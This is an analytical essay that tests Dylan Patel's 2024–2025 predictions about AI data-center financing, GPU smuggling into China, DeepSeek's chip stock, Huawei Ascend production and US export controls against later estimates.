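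Even so, Nvidia said that same month that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. A week later, Patel explained the "OpenAI-Nvidia-Oracle triangle" on another podcast, Invest Like The Best's *Inside the Trillion-Dollar AI Buildout* (2025). In this triangle, Nvidia invests in OpenAI, OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, and Oracle buys chips from Nvidia.

Patel's prediction about GPT-5 failed, and so did Jon Y's about what would happen if it disappointed. Investors' support evidently didn't depend on one release. But GPT-5 was a poor test of their argument, because they had in mind a model that cost perhaps 100 times as much as GPT-4, and GPT-5 probably took only about three times as much compute. Nobody knows yet how investors would react if a model of that larger scale disappointed them.

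### What Stargate's $100 billion meant

In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle joined President Trump to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centers that would start with $100 billion. Musk said they didn't have the money. Two weeks later, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Patel agreed and explained where he thought the $100 billion figure came from.

Patel took the $100 billion to be the total cost of owning and running the Abilene site over several years, with about half going to servers and the rest to the building, power, maintenance and other running costs. The server figure fits his other numbers. He said the servers for the first 100,000 GB200s cost $5 billion to $6 billion, or $50,000 to $60,000 per GPU. The full site would have 1.8 gigawatts for computing, enough for 900,000 GPUs at 2,000 watts each. At the same price per GPU, the servers would cost $45 billion to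 $54 billion.

Only the first 100,000 had funding, because Oracle was paying for them. OpenAI was supposed to contribute $19 billion that it didn't have, and SoftBank would probably have to sell part of its stake in the chip designer Arm. Nobody had signed anything for the rest, and Oracle could still pull out. Patel still thought the money would come once OpenAI released better models, though he called this "a belief".

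Patel's claim that the money would come held up, at least for Abilene, which is now mostly built. His cost breakdown cannot be checked, because the partners have not published one and OpenAI never took the full site he was pricing.

### From profits to debt

Patel gave two reasons why AI in 2024 was not yet like the dot-com boom. Private investors had invested $55 billion to $60 billion in AI that year, compared with about $150 billion a year in the dot-com bubble. The AI boom was also "not debt financed yet", because most of the money came from the profits of the richest companies in history. On BG2 he named one exception, the cloud company CoreWeave, but thought its debt was fairly safe because Microsoft was its main customer.

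Neither reason for thinking this boom safer than the last one still holds. OpenAI's February 2026 round alone was nearly twice what Patel estimated for all private investment in 2024. Large cloud companies have since issued bonds to fund their data centers. Circular deals like those between OpenAI, Nvidia and Oracle also tie the companies' finances together, so trouble at one is more likely to spread to the others. Patel's claim about debt partly held, since it was broadly true when he made it and he did say "yet".

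His version of Pascal's wager has aged similarly. Amazon's spending for 2026 alone is at least four times what he thought a mistake might cost, and Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers have risen to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. It is too early to judge whether the investment will pay off. If revenue follows spending by about two years, as he argued, money spent in 2026 may not start earning a return until 2028.

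## China's chips, DeepSeek and the export controls

Patel thought Chinese companies had the electricity, builders and engineers for large-scale AI, and lacked only chips. Since October 2022 the US had barred Nvidia from selling them its best chips, so Nvidia designed weaker versions for China. The H800 calculated as fast as an H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. After the US banned the H800 too, in late 2023, Nvidia released the H20, which has fast connections and plenty of memory but calculates much more slowly than either.

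### Legal, smuggled and rented chips

Patel said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Nvidia had shipped a million H20s to China in 2024, about a fifth of all its GPUs. That count held up against Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which puts China's H20 imports at almost $18 billion from the chip's introduction in 2024 until the US restricted it in April 2025. At roughly $12,000 each, that is 1.5 million chips.

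He overrated what the H20s could do, though. He put the H20's rated speed at a third of an H100's, when it is about 15%. Those imports total only about 220,000 H100-equivalents. The low speed matters most in training. Memory matters more for running a reasoning model, and the H20's memory is better than the H100's.

Patel estimated that smugglers had brought in another 200,000 to 300,000 GPUs in 2024. He described a photo of a man checking in for a first-class flight from San Francisco to China with a boxed server. The server would have cost about $250,000 and sold for $300,000 in China, a profit that easily covered the airfare. But most of the GPUs went through companies in Singapore and Malaysia.

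Later estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024 are lower than Patel's. The think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and its central estimate was about 140,000 chips. Epoch AI estimated 169,000, with a range from 66,000 to 440,000. Both had to guess how much smuggling goes undetected, so Patel's figure cannot be checked, but it was probably somewhat high.

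Lambert doubted that smuggling could grow from $1 billion to $10 billion without becoming obvious, and Patel agreed. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025. In the largest US case, prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about 80,000 chips worth $2.5 billion. At that price, 280,000 chips would be worth nearly $9 billion. The authorities noticed the Supermicro scheme only after it had grown to billions of dollars. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the US bureau that enforces the controls, told Congress that his officials have more cases and leads than they can handle (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*).

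Patel also called ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, arguably China's largest GPU smuggler, but the activity he then described was legal. He said ByteDance had over 500,000 GPUs, mostly rented from Oracle, Google and smaller cloud companies, and used them mainly to recommend videos. The count cannot be checked, but if it is right, ByteDance alone had about as many GPUs as smugglers brought into China in 2024 and 2025 together. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote that ByteDance could still rent Nvidia's newest chips abroad and had trained its Seed models in the US.

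### DeepSeek's 2,000 chips and its 50,000

DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800s. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calculates the cost of that run. Training took 3.7 days per trillion tokens, so the full 14.8 trillion took about 55 days, or roughly 2.7 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.3 million. Many readers mistook this figure, rounded up to $6 million in headlines, for everything DeepSeek had spent.

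Patel thought DeepSeek had "closer to 50,000 GPUs", which it shared with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, for trading, research and answering users. That is consistent with DeepSeek using 2,048 chips for a single training run. Lambert added that the experiments behind a notable model usually take two to four times as much compute as the final run. Meta had trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s and had bought more than 400,000 GPUs, so if Patel's estimate was right, both companies used about 4% of their chips to train their best-known model.

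Three days before the podcast, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) had broken the total down in *DeepSeek Debates* into about 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and an unstated number of H20s. If the other 30,000 were H20s, the whole stock was equivalent to only about 25,000 H100s. Patel and his colleagues estimated that the servers cost $1.6 billion.

In October, Patel had said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that China's best models seemed to come from a company with 10,000 or 16,000 GPUs. He didn't name the company, but he had just been talking about DeepSeek. If he meant DeepSeek, his estimate of its GPU count at least tripled in four months.

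The H100s are the most disputed part of the estimate, because Nvidia could never legally sell them to China. Patel said smugglers had supplied them. A senior US official said in June 2025 that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s, while Nvidia said its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Nobody has published a full count, so the 50,000 figure cannot be checked.

Patel and his co-authors also suspected that DeepSeek had withheld R1's compute figure because it would reveal how many GPUs the company really had. DeepSeek published the figure in *Nature* that September, reporting that it had used 512 H800s and spent $294,000 to turn V3 into R1. That is about a twentieth of V3's cost, and DeepSeek would hardly have needed a secret stockpile of GPUs to do it, although the figure again leaves out earlier experiments.

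On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% as investors concluded that AI companies might need fewer chips. Patel called this a misreading. He said people were comparing the cost of one DeepSeek training run with all of OpenAI's costs. He also argued that cheaper AI would increase demand for chips, as the price of renting H100s from Amazon already suggested. Lambert thought the market's reaction was reasonable in some ways. Patel's claim about demand held, since Nvidia's revenue grew by about 65% over the following year.

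### How many chips Huawei could make

China's main alternative to Nvidia is Huawei's Ascend line. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures for Huawei. In October 2024 Patel estimated that SMIC could process 25,000 to 35,000 silicon wafers a month at 7 nanometers, the level of technology the Ascend needs, and get 50 to 80 good chips from each:

25,000 × 50 × 12 = 15 million chips a year

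35,000 × 80 × 12 = 33.6 million chips a year

Yet he estimated that year's Ascend 910B output at 600,000 chips, which by his own figures would need only 625 to 1,000 wafers a month, or 2% to 4% of capacity.

Patel's explanation was that Huawei used most of its wafers for phones and other products. Phone processors make better business sense, and because they are small, a smaller share of them contain a defect. He was also generous about the Ascend's yield, the share of chips that work. Only about 80 chips of that size fit on a wafer, so his upper figure would require every one to work, even though he called the yields bad. But yield explains little of the gap, because even if only a third worked, SMIC could make at least eight million a year.

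Patel's calculation also left out two foreign suppliers. One was TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, from TSMC in violation of the export controls. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* estimates that these were enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs and 1.05 million of the newer 910Cs, which use two dies each.

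The other supplier was Samsung, which sold China high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. Patel and colleagues estimated that Samsung had sent 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them in the month between the US announcing a ban in December 2024 and enforcing it. Stacks from other sources brought China's estimated total to 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

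Official and private estimates of Ascend output differ widely. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips at most that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025).

| Year | Patel, October 2024 | Kessler, June 2025 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Epoch AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 600,000 | – | 507,000 | – |
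| 2025 | more than 1 million | 200,000 | 805,000 | 800,000 |
| 2026 | – | – | 250,000–300,000 with Chinese HBM alone | 1.5 million |

Patel's October figures were on the right scale but about a fifth too high in both years. Kessler's number is the outlier, possibly because it leaves out chips that Huawei could assemble from its foreign stock.

The September 2025 forecast that output would fall in 2026 was wrong, although Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to supply about 240,000 chips, close to what Patel and colleagues predicted. Half of the 1.5 million chips are the 950PR, a new Huawei design that apparently uses slower, more plentiful memory. Leftover and smuggled HBM supplies the rest. The total still amounts to only 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the compute Nvidia will ship in 2026.

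### Whether China could pool its chips

American companies divide the country's chips among themselves. Patel argued that if Xi Jinping became convinced that scaling works, he could send every chip in China to one company, which could match any single US lab. Foreign chips alone would be enough to train a model with 1e27 FLOP by 2026, he said. The 600,000 Ascends, put in one cluster, could train a bigger model in 2025 than any US lab could, and by 2028 or 2029 China might be ahead. He said power would not be an obstacle because China could build a gigawatt data center in six months, and could hide one by closing an aluminum mill and using its electricity.

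The claim about the Ascends was wrong by his own numbers. At 400 teraflops (400 trillion operations per second) each, 600,000 Ascends equal about 240,000 H100s. That is roughly a quarter of the US cluster he forecast in the same interview and half of the largest US site at the end of 2025. The Ascends could still have reached 1e27 FLOP in about four months at 40% utilization, so that part of the claim was feasible on paper.

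The broader claim seems to have held up better. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. That would put the total at about two million, four times the compute of the largest US site. But these chips were of many kinds and had many owners, so a single training run could hardly have used them all.

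Jon Y thought centralizing computing power would be dangerous for China. A huge cluster would attract attention, and he imagined a computer worm switching off its GPUs one after another during a big training run. He also worried that the government might put "an idiot bureaucrat" in charge and create a single point of failure. Patel conceded that research would suffer if fewer teams could try their own ideas.

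There is no public evidence that China pooled its chips. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot kept training separately, and each was short of compute. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Beijing licensed ByteDance and Tencent individually when it let in the first of Nvidia's more powerful H200s in August 2026. There is also no public record of a Chinese training run of 1e27 FLOP. It is impossible to check whether China could have matched a US lab by pooling its chips, because it apparently never tried.

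It is too early to know whether China will lead in 2028 or 2029, but it looks unlikely. Huawei's entire output for 2026 provides less compute than xAI's Colossus 2 site. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to remain around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese HBM.

### Two arguments about the controls

In October 2024 Patel thought the US was limiting chips too strictly relative to the tools for making them. In his view, the US had to limit chip sales to hold back Chinese AI, but to hold back China's chip industry too, it had to sell China better chips than China could make. Instead, it let China buy tools good enough to make better chips than Nvidia could sell there. China had recently accounted for about 48% of revenue at ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print chip patterns. The rules also covered particular SMIC sites rather than the whole company, so SMIC could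 import tools into Beijing, supposedly for older chips, and use them for advanced ones.

He compared the controls to taking pieces out of a jigsaw puzzle one at a time, which showed China exactly what to replace. He thought the US should either smash the whole table or leave China alone. Jon Y replied that nobody could stop China's chip industry from progressing, and that it was hard to call the controls a failure without knowing what they were meant to achieve.

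Patel's criticism was partly right. SMIC's advanced capacity kept growing, to an estimated 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and McGuire (2025) told Congress that controls on chipmaking tools were the US's most decisive leverage. But memory was the tighter limit, and the US banned sales of advanced HBM to China two months after the interview. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues concluded that the controls were working, and that without them Huawei could have made over five million 910Cs in 2026.

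In February 2025 Patel made a different argument, that the controls were "absolutely guaranteeing" that China would win in the long run if AI did not transform society within about five to ten years. Lambert's reasoning was that Nvidia and TSMC would lose sales they needed to pay for the next generation, while China subsidized its own industry until it could supply everyone. If AI transformed society sooner, which Patel expected, an early lead in compute would compound.

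Lambert didn't think the controls could stop China from training good models, since DeepSeek had needed only 2,000 GPUs, but he thought they could limit how much AI China could run. DeepSeek's experience supports him, because it had to turn away new users after releasing R1 and later served the model slowly to save compute. Patel also objected that the more the US cut China off from advanced chips, the less China would lose by attacking or blockading Taiwan.

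The argument about time assumes that the controls drive China to build its own industry. Seven months later, Patel and his co-authors wrote that China was already trying to do so before the controls, and that selling it chips wouldn't change that. If they were right, the controls still cost American companies sales, but they can hardly be what guarantees a Chinese victory.

### What happened to the rules

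Patel said in February 2025 that Nvidia had canceled its H20 orders for the year, and inferred that it expected a ban. His inference about the ban held up, since in April the US began requiring a license to export the H20 to China. But Nvidia then took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments, so it evidently hadn't canceled all its orders.

Patel was wrong about the AI diffusion rule, which he thought Trump would keep and might even strengthen. The Biden administration had issued the rule in its last week to limit how many AI chips most countries could buy and how large a cluster Chinese companies could rent. The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. Chinese companies can still generally rent chips abroad.

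The US allowed H20 sales to China again in July 2025, but China then restricted imports. In December Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which calculates more than six times as fast as the H20. A rule in January 2026 let officials approve these sales case by case. The think tank IFP estimated that the rule could permit up to a million chips (*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?*, 2026). Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization (The Star, *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*, 2026).

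Far fewer chips arrived than the US approved. By May 2026, the US had licensed the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, none of which had yet shipped, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, which would be about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. It then stopped shipping them without explanation, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

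China's own import restrictions suggest that it wants a domestic chip industry even when it can buy American chips, which weakens Patel's February argument. It is too early to judge his prediction about who will win in the long run.
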